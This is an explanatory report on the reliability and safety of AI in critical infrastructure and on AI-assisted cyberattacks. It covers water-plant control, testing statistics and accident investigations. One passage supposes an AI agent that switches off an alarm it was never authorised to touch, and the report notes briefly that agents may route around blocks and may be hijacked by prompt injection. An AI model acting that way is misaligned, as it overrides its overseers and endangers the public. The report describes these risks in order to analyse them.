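# Failures of AI in safety-critical systems and AI in cyber warfare: the evidence on large-scale harm and on safeguards

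## How AI can contribute to disaster by failing or by attacking

Artificial intelligence now helps run equipment that people's lives depend on, and helps people break into such equipment. Either use could contribute to a disaster. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, destroy property or badly damage the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists many examples, including aircraft flight controls, ventilators, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and water treatment.

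The safest of these systems set a high standard for any new component. In 2022 the fatality risk on jet airliners was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers achieved this largely by using parts whose behaviour they had specified in advance and could check against the specification. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote, and nobody can reliably predict from its internal numbers what it will do in a new situation. Learned components range from small models that predict when a pump will wear out to the large language models behind chatbots.

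### Hazard, risk and severity at a water plant

A drinking-water plant studied in *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows how the basic terms relate to each other. The plant draws on a river that freezes in winter. It pumps the river water into a mixing tank, where chemicals make the solids clump together, and then pulls the water through a membrane that holds the solids back. Several times a day, it cleans the membrane by running the process in reverse, which operators call backwashing.

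A hazard is a potential source of harm. At a water treatment plant, dirty river water and stored treatment chemicals are both hazards. Neither hurts anyone until some event exposes people to it, such as a dosing pump running at the wrong rate overnight. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes hazard, event and consequence, which is useful because each offers a different place to intervene. The plant can reduce the hazard by storing a less dangerous chemical, make the event less likely by fitting a more reliable pump, or prevent the consequence by shutting the valve to the town before bad water gets out.

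Severity is how bad the harm is, and risk combines severity with how often the harm occurs. The two need separate attention. Suppose one fault at a plant makes ten people ill every ten years, and another makes 10,000 people ill every 10,000 years. Both average one illness a year. But the first fault will probably show up in the plant's logbook within a decade or two, while the second will most likely not appear there until it makes 10,000 people ill.

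No plant has zero risk, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level, which society has to decide. That level differs between a passenger jet and the same aircraft in military service. Engineers then give each system or subsystem a target safety integrity level, from 1 for systems such as traffic lights to 4 for electronic flight controls. Higher levels require more redundancy and testing. In many industries the owner also presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety in this sense is separate from security, which concerns keeping intruders out and information intact.

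Chin reserves the word "catastrophic" for widespread harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order. A failure at one town's waterworks cannot cause harm on that scale. A failure has to spread or repeat to come close.

### The layers of the plant

The plant's operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control its equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop at the centre of OT. A sensor measures something, such as the cloudiness of the water, and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target and sends a command to a valve, breaker or motor. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer built for this job. The plant that Janjua and colleagues studied reports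 480 sensor values every second. Operators follow the process on screens, where they can also change the targets.

Equipment may have, in addition to its normal controls, a protection system that brings it to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. This system has its own sensors and logic, so it still works if the controller fails completely. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear sites typically have full versions, while a small waterworks may have little more than a switch that cuts the dosing pump. Designers used to keep protection systems physically separate from everything else. Some modern products let them communicate with the normal controls, which gives operators more information but could also let a fault or an intruder pass from one to the other.

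OT was once isolated from office IT, which handles email, billing and purchasing. Companies have since connected the two so that managers can see production data and engineers can work remotely, and NIST notes that this removes much of the plant's isolation. A well-maintained boundary between them has firewalls, separate logins for each side, and sometimes gateways that let data flow in only one direction.

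AI has established or potential uses at each of these levels. The table draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of six allied countries.

| Layer | Job in the water plant | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, valves, pumps | Measure and move the water | Source of data for training models |
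| PLCs | Hold dose and flow at their targets | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help keep a known safe state |
| Operator screens | Show the plant's state and take commands | Early warning of equipment faults |
| Site-wide supervision | Keeps records and supports operations | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| Office IT | Runs the business | Language models, AI agents, detection of intruders |

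### Where AI can do harm

At many plants, AI only gives advice. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes tools across the United States that help operators understand plant conditions but leave decisions to them. Such tools can still cause harm when operators trust output that is wrong. A language model can produce a plausible but false answer, and frequent false alarms can distract staff from a real one. CISA also warns that operators who rely on the tool may, over time, lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

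Elsewhere AI adjusts the equipment itself. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that can change chemical dosing, pumping and air blowers on its own, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. Operators can always take over, partly because they know things the software does not, such as, in the chief executive's example, that a football game will drive up the load. *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants* reports that the engineering firm Jacobs has put machine-learning models into eight full-scale plants, starting with one in Tucson in April 2022. Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that a California water district piloting AI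 control on an industrial controller inside the plant network cut the airflow to a treatment basin by as much as 31%.

Janjua and colleagues, one of whom co-founded RLCore, explain how a learned controller for water treatment could go wrong without any part breaking. It may learn, correctly, that more chemical makes the water clearer. Then bad weather muddies the river. The controller has no weather data, so it mispredicts the cloudiness and sets the wrong dose. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it meets in use. Such shifts are common. The spring thaw brings a surge of cloudy water full of organic matter, readings jump after staff clean the sensors, and the normal range of many readings changes during backwashing.

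Some errors also take a long time to show. Changing the chemical dose alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but too much of the chemical can degrade the filter over months. In tests by Janjua and colleagues, a model that kept learning while in use predicted better than one that had stopped learning beforehand. Continued learning helps when the river changes, but it also means that the model running in June differs somewhat from the one engineers tested in January.

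Putting a learned component into the protection system is harder to justify, since few other safeguards remain if it fails. CISA holds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and the National Academies report that some safety standards explicitly forbid some applications of machine learning. A more promising arrangement, which engineers call runtime assurance, lets the complex AI run the process while a simple, verified monitor overrides it before the process leaves safe limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes runtime assurance among ten principles for managing AI that acts on its own.

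Any of these systems can be attacked. An intruder might tamper with the data a model learns from, or use prompt injection, planting text that a language model will read and treat as an instruction. Image recognition can be fooled by changes too small for the eye to see. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus, altered in this way, that a well-known neural network labelled an ostrich. AI can also open new routes into the plant, because a model in a vendor's cloud needs a connection that supplies it with plant data. CISA advises owners to send that data out rather than give the model standing access to the OT network.

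AI can also contribute to disaster from outside the plant, when an attacker uses it. Researchers estimate uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, by comparing groups with and without access. They also test AI on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and measuring attack or defence. Much of the risk depends on who can get the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control, and the developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. So when a developer restricts a dangerous ability in its best closed model, defenders may have a year or less before an open-weight model offers a similar one.

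Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether this helps a waterworks depends on how fast it can install the fixes. A defensive AI that is allowed to cut connections or stop equipment also acts as a kind of controller, so a false alarm can shut down the plant.

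### Accidents, misuse and agents outside their instructions

Suppose an AI-controlled pump has added far too much of a treatment chemical to the water supplied to a town. The pump's own record may look the same whether the cause was an accident or misuse. In an accident, the controller might have chosen the wrong dose because the water was unlike anything in its training data. In a case of misuse, a person who wanted to cause harm might have used AI to gain access to the pump.

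Or the cause may have been an AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Suppose the plant's managers told an agent to cut chemical and staff costs, and it switched off an alarm that kept interrupting its work. The agent acted competently, but it did something nobody had authorised and caused harm nobody wanted. Chin accounts for such cases by treating intent separately from competence, since a model can fail at something people want or succeed at something they do not want. Disabling one alarm is far short of the extreme case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

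The categories can overlap. An attacker who hijacks the plant's own agent through prompt injection is misusing it, even though the agent itself departs from its owner's instructions. The distinction still matters for choosing safeguards. A spare pump protects well against random breakdown, because two pumps seldom fail by chance in the same hour, but it protects much less well against someone who means to disable both. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. A capable agent may resemble the attacker in this respect, since it can look for another route when something blocks the first.

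### What makes a local failure large

One flaw can affect many places when they use identical equipment. A common-cause failure is when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at the same time. For example, if a controller and its identical spare are each down one day in a thousand and fail independently, both are down at once one day in a million. If one failure in twenty instead comes from something they share, such as a bad software update, both are down about one day in 20,000, which is fifty times as often. Copies of an AI model also share blind spots, so they can fail together. Jacobs builds a separate model for each plant's treatment process, which should reduce the problem, though the models still depend on one company's cloud product.

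Services also depend on each other. NIST describes a chain of failures that begins when a power company's control network loses a microwave link. Operators can no longer monitor or control part of the grid, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes widespread blackouts. Refineries, pipelines and water plants that need the electricity then stop. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will have "normal accidents", in which small failures combine in unforeseen ways. His idea fits this chain well, because a fault in a power company's network can stop a distant water plant. Chin applies the same idea to AI.

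The faster an AI system acts, the less likely a person is to step in. At the plant in the study by Janjua and colleagues, staff typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day. Martha White of RLCore says in WaterWorld that software can make changes every five minutes, which people cannot do. That would be 288 decisions a day, and no operator would review them all. Water treatment leaves some time to respond because tanks hold a reserve, but some industrial control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds.

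A security flaw that a company's IT department fixes overnight can stay open much longer in a plant. NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years, while operational technology (OT) often lasts 10 to 15 or more, and some of it runs operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. Owners often have to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead, test every change before installing it, and wait for the single vendor that services the equipment. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, but this works only if staff remember how to use it.

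### What evidence can show about events that have not happened

Evidence about a disaster that has not happened is always indirect, but policymakers who wait for better evidence may leave serious harms unguarded against. Theory can show what ordinary testing cannot guarantee, however extensive, but it cannot predict which failure will occur or when. Accident investigations establish causes in detail, though only for accidents that occurred, many of which involved older automation. Operating records give real failure rates over many hours of use, but they are weak evidence about failures too rare to have appeared in those hours or about conditions the equipment has not met. A recorded attack proves that such an attack is possible, but victims do not report every attack, and future attackers may be less restrained than past ones. Controlled tests can isolate what AI adds, but a cyber range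 differs from a working plant, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world risk. Damage models estimate the deaths or financial losses a scenario would cause, and are only as good as their assumptions about how failures spread. Crisis simulations show how people or AI models choose under simulated pressure, which may differ from how they would choose in a real crisis.

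## Why rare failures of learned components are hard to rule out

Testing alone can show that a component almost never fails only if the test runs far longer than is practical. This statistical limit applies to ordinary software as much as to AI. Learned components make the problem worse because engineers have fewer other ways to check them and test conditions may not resemble the conditions of use.

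### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a water company runs a new dosing controller for 1,000 hours and sees no failures. The controller could be perfect, but one that fails every 500 hours on average would also run for 1,000 hours without failing about one time in seven.

If the controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which shrinks as λ grows. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which a failure-free test would have only a 5% chance, so that e^(−λT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, so λ is about 3/T. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after T hours with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T. For the dosing controller, the limit is three failures per 1,000 hours, or about one every two weeks.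 The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 hours of testing cannot establish that.

The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed anyone.

Aviation sets a much harder target than a waterworks does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for equipment on civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.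 Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years. If a single failure occurred during the test, engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total to support the same claim.

Self-driving cars face an easier target, but developers still cannot show by test-driving that the cars meet it. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without killing anyone to show that it is probably no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the car is better than human drivers, or measuring its death rate with any precision, would take billions of miles.

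| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

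Measuring the rate of common events takes far less driving. A developer can learn about minor crashes within months. But estimating the death rate from them requires assuming that the same proportion of crashes are fatal for AI drivers as for human drivers, and AI drivers may make different mistakes.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND and two car-industry groups used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for data with zero to ten fatal crashes. This problem has little effect on the figures above. Kalra and Paddock did not use the approximation to calculate the 275 million miles, and the larger figures assume about 100 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be accurate.

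### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test

Engineers assign software a failure rate even though it does not wear out and, for any given input and internal state, is either always right or always wrong. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so failures occur unpredictably too.

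Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. They assumed that this trend would continue until the failure rate reached one in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with this generous assumption, finding the last bug alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

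Rare failures are hard to rule out because frequent faults get fixed early, leaving those that rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and engineers can only be sure it hasn't by running the repaired program for a long time again.

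An engineer who fixes one line of ordinary code can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged. That argument is much weaker for a learned component, because fixing it means retraining it, which can change millions of parameters at once. The argument is weaker still for a controller that keeps learning while in use.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no knowledge of a program, and then watches it run for T hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another T hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify an even bet on the next thousand, but provide almost no evidence about the next billion.

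### When the backup fails too

Engineers normally reach very high reliability by combining less reliable parts, but much of the benefit is lost when the parts can fail from a shared cause. Suppose a protection system has two channels, either of which can shut down the plant, and each fails to respond once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

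Checking that the channels are independent would take a lot of testing. Testers would need 30,000 demands with no joint failure to show that joint failures are rarer than one in 10,000, and three million to show that they are rarer than one in a million. Butler and Finelli give an example of how a shorter test can mislead. Three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a voting mechanism masks any error that only one of them makes. Suppose that two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not detect a joint failure. Engineers who concluded from the test that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

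Experiments suggest that shared failures are common. In one described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson obtained 27 separately written versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on only 0.07% of the inputs, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would allow. Later experiments had similar results. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that using several versions does improve reliability, though much less than it would if the versions failed independently. People make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

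This reasoning carries over to learned components. Two companies might build vision systems separately, but if both train them mainly on photographs taken in daylight, both systems may miss the same pedestrian on a foggy night. The overlap in failures could be larger when two products start from the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, because both may inherit its weaknesses. Engineers would have to measure the overlap for each pair of models. A safer choice is a backup that works on a different physical principle. The National Academies suggest radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), since these can work well in conditions where recognition from camera images fails.

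### What is different about learned components

The calculations above assume that the hours of testing resemble the hours of use, which is not true under distribution shift. Suppose a controller fails once in a million hours in normal conditions but once in 100 hours during floods, and floods take up 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. Its overall rate is 11 failures per million hours. A test run only in normal conditions would find a rate of one per million, however long it lasted.

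Developers can check that the training and test data include a few known conditions, such as floods, but the National Academies explain why this is hard to do in general. A camera image consists of so many numbers that every image is far from every other one, so it is hard to define which images the training data "covers". Many developers also use data that someone collected for another purpose. Current methods also have trouble determining whether a new input resembles the training data, and a controller would need that information to hand over to something safer.

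It would help if a model reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down and takes more pictures when its uncertainty is high. The danger is a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence. Testers can use a few thousand examples to check whether answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. To check a claim of 99.9999999%, they would need billions of examples, just as they would to measure such a rare failure rate directly. Confidence scores that are accurate on familiar inputs may also be wrong on unfamiliar ones, where they matter most.

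Adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, also undermine the statistics, because a failure rate describes inputs that arrive by chance. If only one possible input in a billion causes a failure, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for it and use it every time. A photograph, for example, might contain 150,000 numbers. An attacker can change each one too slightly for anyone to notice, but choose the changes so that they all push the model toward the same wrong answer and together have a large effect. This is how the model came to label the altered school bus an ostrich.

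Learned components also lack a written specification to test against. According to the National Academies, the training examples serve as the specification instead. Developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody has written a rule that separates every image containing a pedestrian from every image without one. Testers therefore depend on people to label the correct answers. If the labellers mislabel one image in 1,000, the test cannot confirm an error rate much below that. Engineers also cannot find gaps by reading the model, as they might with a short program, because they cannot yet interpret most of its internal numbers.

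### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies' 2025 report traces many of these difficulties to a divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. The best algorithm it cites on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, classified 97% of images correctly, and machine-learning researchers consider such results excellent. Safety engineers commonly ask for an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since the report gives no unit for the one-in-a-billion figure, and a car that misreads one image usually gets another a fraction of a second later. But the gap is so wide that the units hardly matter. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers have to design the rest of the system to tolerate a component that makes mistakes.

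Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers also have different goals. Frueh quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee that wrote the report, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, such as hitting a pedestrian. George Pappas, the committee's chair, added that safety engineers narrow the conditions in which a system operates until it performs safely enough. Machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. They also tend to study the model in isolation, while safety engineers start from the harm and work back through the whole system. According to the report, the two groups have very little contact, machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and companies have already put some systems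 into public use without establishing that they are safe.

The report describes what was known at the end of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should fail less often, but that does not make their safety easier to prove. Kalra and Paddock note that the better self-driving cars perform, the more miles they must be driven to measure their performance.

### Are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

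Engineers could know the failure rate of every component and still not know how safe the plant is. Three schools of thought disagree about why this is so and what to do about it.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Perrow also doubts the usual remedy of adding warnings and safeguards, because each addition makes the system more complex and can create a new kind of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown.

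According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from within the high-reliability school, the school's founders started from the opposite observation, that some complex organisations did dangerous work under time pressure and made almost no errors. They looked for the explanation in the organisations' culture and in how authority shifted between normal times and emergencies.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both schools, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Nancy Leveson said, in remarks reported by the trade magazine Control, that accidents increasingly happen when nothing has failed, because of flaws in the design and in how the parts interact. For example, staff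 at a water plant might clean a sensor, as they should, and its readings correctly jump. A learned controller then changes the dose, as its training implies it should, but the new dose is wrong. Testing the sensor or the controller alone would not have revealed this problem. Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem, which means identifying the dangerous states of the whole system and making sure that something keeps it out of them.

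Perrow's theory is a useful warning about adding AI to monitor other AI. But it is difficult to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and the safety record of airliners shows that a complex technology can have very few fatal accidents. Good organisation may explain part of such records, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the findings on high-reliability organisations are of much use for complex, high-risk systems. Learned components add to this doubt, because careful organisations rely on staff who understand their equipment, and a retrained model may behave differently from the one they know.

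Leveson's approach seems the most useful of the three for learned components. A chemist can specify a dose that the plant must never exceed, even though nobody can specify the right dose for every state of the river. Engineers can enforce that limit with a simple device that they can test thoroughly, which is the idea behind runtime assurance.

### How much simulation, prior evidence and narrow conditions help

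Critics of the pessimistic calculations reply that any sensible engineer supplements real-world testing with simulation, existing knowledge, or limits on where the system operates. Each of these helps, but how much depends on the system.

Simulation helps most with slow processes. A dosing controller that makes one decision every five minutes would make 36 billion decisions in three billion hours. If a computer could simulate each one in a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers would finish in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli saw this exception but set it aside because the systems that concerned them, such as flight controls, process ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more,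 such as whether the simulation equipment works properly and whether the program that judges the answers is right. For a learned controller, the simulated river may also behave differently from the real one. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition, running it longer will not reduce that chance.

Prior evidence means whatever engineers knew before the test, such as the record of similar products. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such knowledge openly when they have seen no failures, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Different ways of representing complete ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. The argument is a fair criticism of applying the rule of three mechanically, because a valve whose design has worked in thousands of plants for 30 years deserves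 more trust than its latest 1,000-hour test alone would justify.

But the prior evidence has to be strong, and for new software it rarely is. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who needs an even chance that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The engineer must already believe that the program is almost that reliable before the test begins. Even if a company's last ten products all met the target, the probability that the next one will miss it is 1/12, or about 8%, if nothing else is known. That estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. Learned components that use new designs and new data have even less past evidence to draw on.

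A small doubt about a strong safety claim can also greatly raise the estimated probability of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety arguments should state how confident experts are in each claim, because such claims are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but can say nothing about how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail every time. The expert's overall probability of failure could therefore be as high as about one in 100, or roughly 1,000 times the claimed limit.

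Engineers can make better use of prior evidence by pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that this design makes the pair's failure probability easy to calculate. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers put the chance that the simple channel contains any dangerous fault at 1%, multiplying the two gives a failure probability for the pair of at most one in 100,000. They can be multiplied because the simple channel either contains a fault or doesn't, regardless of whether the complex channel fails on a given demand. The complex channel could be a learned component, provided its failure rate holds in the conditions it will meet. The approach would not work with two learned components, because nobody could credibly argue that either was free of faults.

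Limiting the conditions of use makes rare failures easier to rule out. A driverless shuttle bus on one mapped route in good weather will encounter fewer unexpected situations than a car that can go anywhere, and its developer can collect test data for the whole route. The developer still has to make sure, and test, that the bus detects when those conditions no longer hold, such as when fog comes in.

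Plant designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance from 1991 that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is practical. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini insist that they never proposed one numerical limit for all software, since a protection system with a few lines of code is very different from an air traffic control network. They also found that some requirements had become stricter without better ways to check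 them. For example, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier system at Sizewell B.

Some doubt will usually remain when a system is ready for use, and only use can reduce it further. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, and regulations that change as results come in. But a pilot exposes the public to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Littlewood and Strigini would have regulators acknowledge this risk openly by setting a less demanding requirement for the first years of operation and treating that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

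## What accident investigations show about automated systems

Most of the serious automation accidents that investigators have reconstructed in detail involved conventional software. Examples include the Therac-25 overdoses, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the 2003 North American blackout and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Learned components played a part in two well-documented road accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road in 2023. In each case the first fault was fairly ordinary, and it did great harm because the safeguards that should have stopped it were missing or weak.

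### A radiation machine that relied on software

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with radiation. It could aim a weak electron beam directly at the patient, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. According to Leveson in *Medical Devices*, it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died.

The main account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In some of the accidents, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within a few seconds. The software did not process the change correctly, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. Feitelson, in a lecture of the same title about the article, calls this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. An earlier model had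 hardware interlocks that would have blocked the beam, but the designers of the Therac-25 left them out and trusted the software. The screen showed only an error number. Operators saw such messages often and could resume treatment by pressing one key.

Hospitals and the manufacturer were slow to recognize the pattern of overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel stripes of reddened skin after treatment. The manufacturer had modified the Yakima machine three months earlier because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, yet staff kept treating her with it. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after investigators understood later accidents. The manufacturer eventually added hardware protection. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that where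 engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced a sensor on a Lion Air aircraft after repeated speed and altitude faults. The replacement gave readings about 21 degrees too high. A proper installation test would have revealed this, but the engineers did not record the test values. On the flight to Jakarta that night, MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times before the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail surface, and the captain continued the flight. The captain's maintenance entry listed three warnings but did not mention that the stall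 alarm had shaken the control column for the whole flight or that the crew had switched off the motor. The captain also filed a safety report, but it was outside office hours, and nobody in the safety department read it before the next flight.

Another crew took off the next morning with the same sensor. Each time the pilots corrected the nose-down movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The captain kept correcting it, then handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the force needed to hold the nose up rose above 100 pounds. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, and that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors.

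Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS quickly, so it rated the danger in normal flight low enough for the system to rely on one sensor. During development, it raised the tail surface movement that one activation could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could push the surface to its limit. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have worked on every aircraft, but because of a software mistake it worked only on those with an optional display. Boeing had found this mistake before the crash and left it for the next software update.

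On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, as Key.Aero reports. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people in total. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, concluded that a bird had probably broken the sensor this time. Pilots knew about MCAS by then, and according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered airlines to give them Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors before acting.

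### Silent alarms and a faulty file

On 14 August 2003 the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. As IT World Canada explains, this program gave operators visual and audible signs of events on their part of the grid. They got no warning that it had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Meanwhile a power plant had shut down, and three high-voltage lines had short-circuited on trees that the company had failed to trim, according to EEPower. When one more line failed, neighbouring lines overloaded, and the failure spread across eight US states and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people.

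The operators could have limited the damage if they had known. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports investigators' finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system near Cleveland. The alarm fault was another race condition, in about four million lines of code. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) quotes the vendor as saying the software had run for over three million hours without the fault appearing. By the rule of three, that record supports a failure rate below one in a million hours, but not a rate of zero. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) listed mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties as its first remedy.

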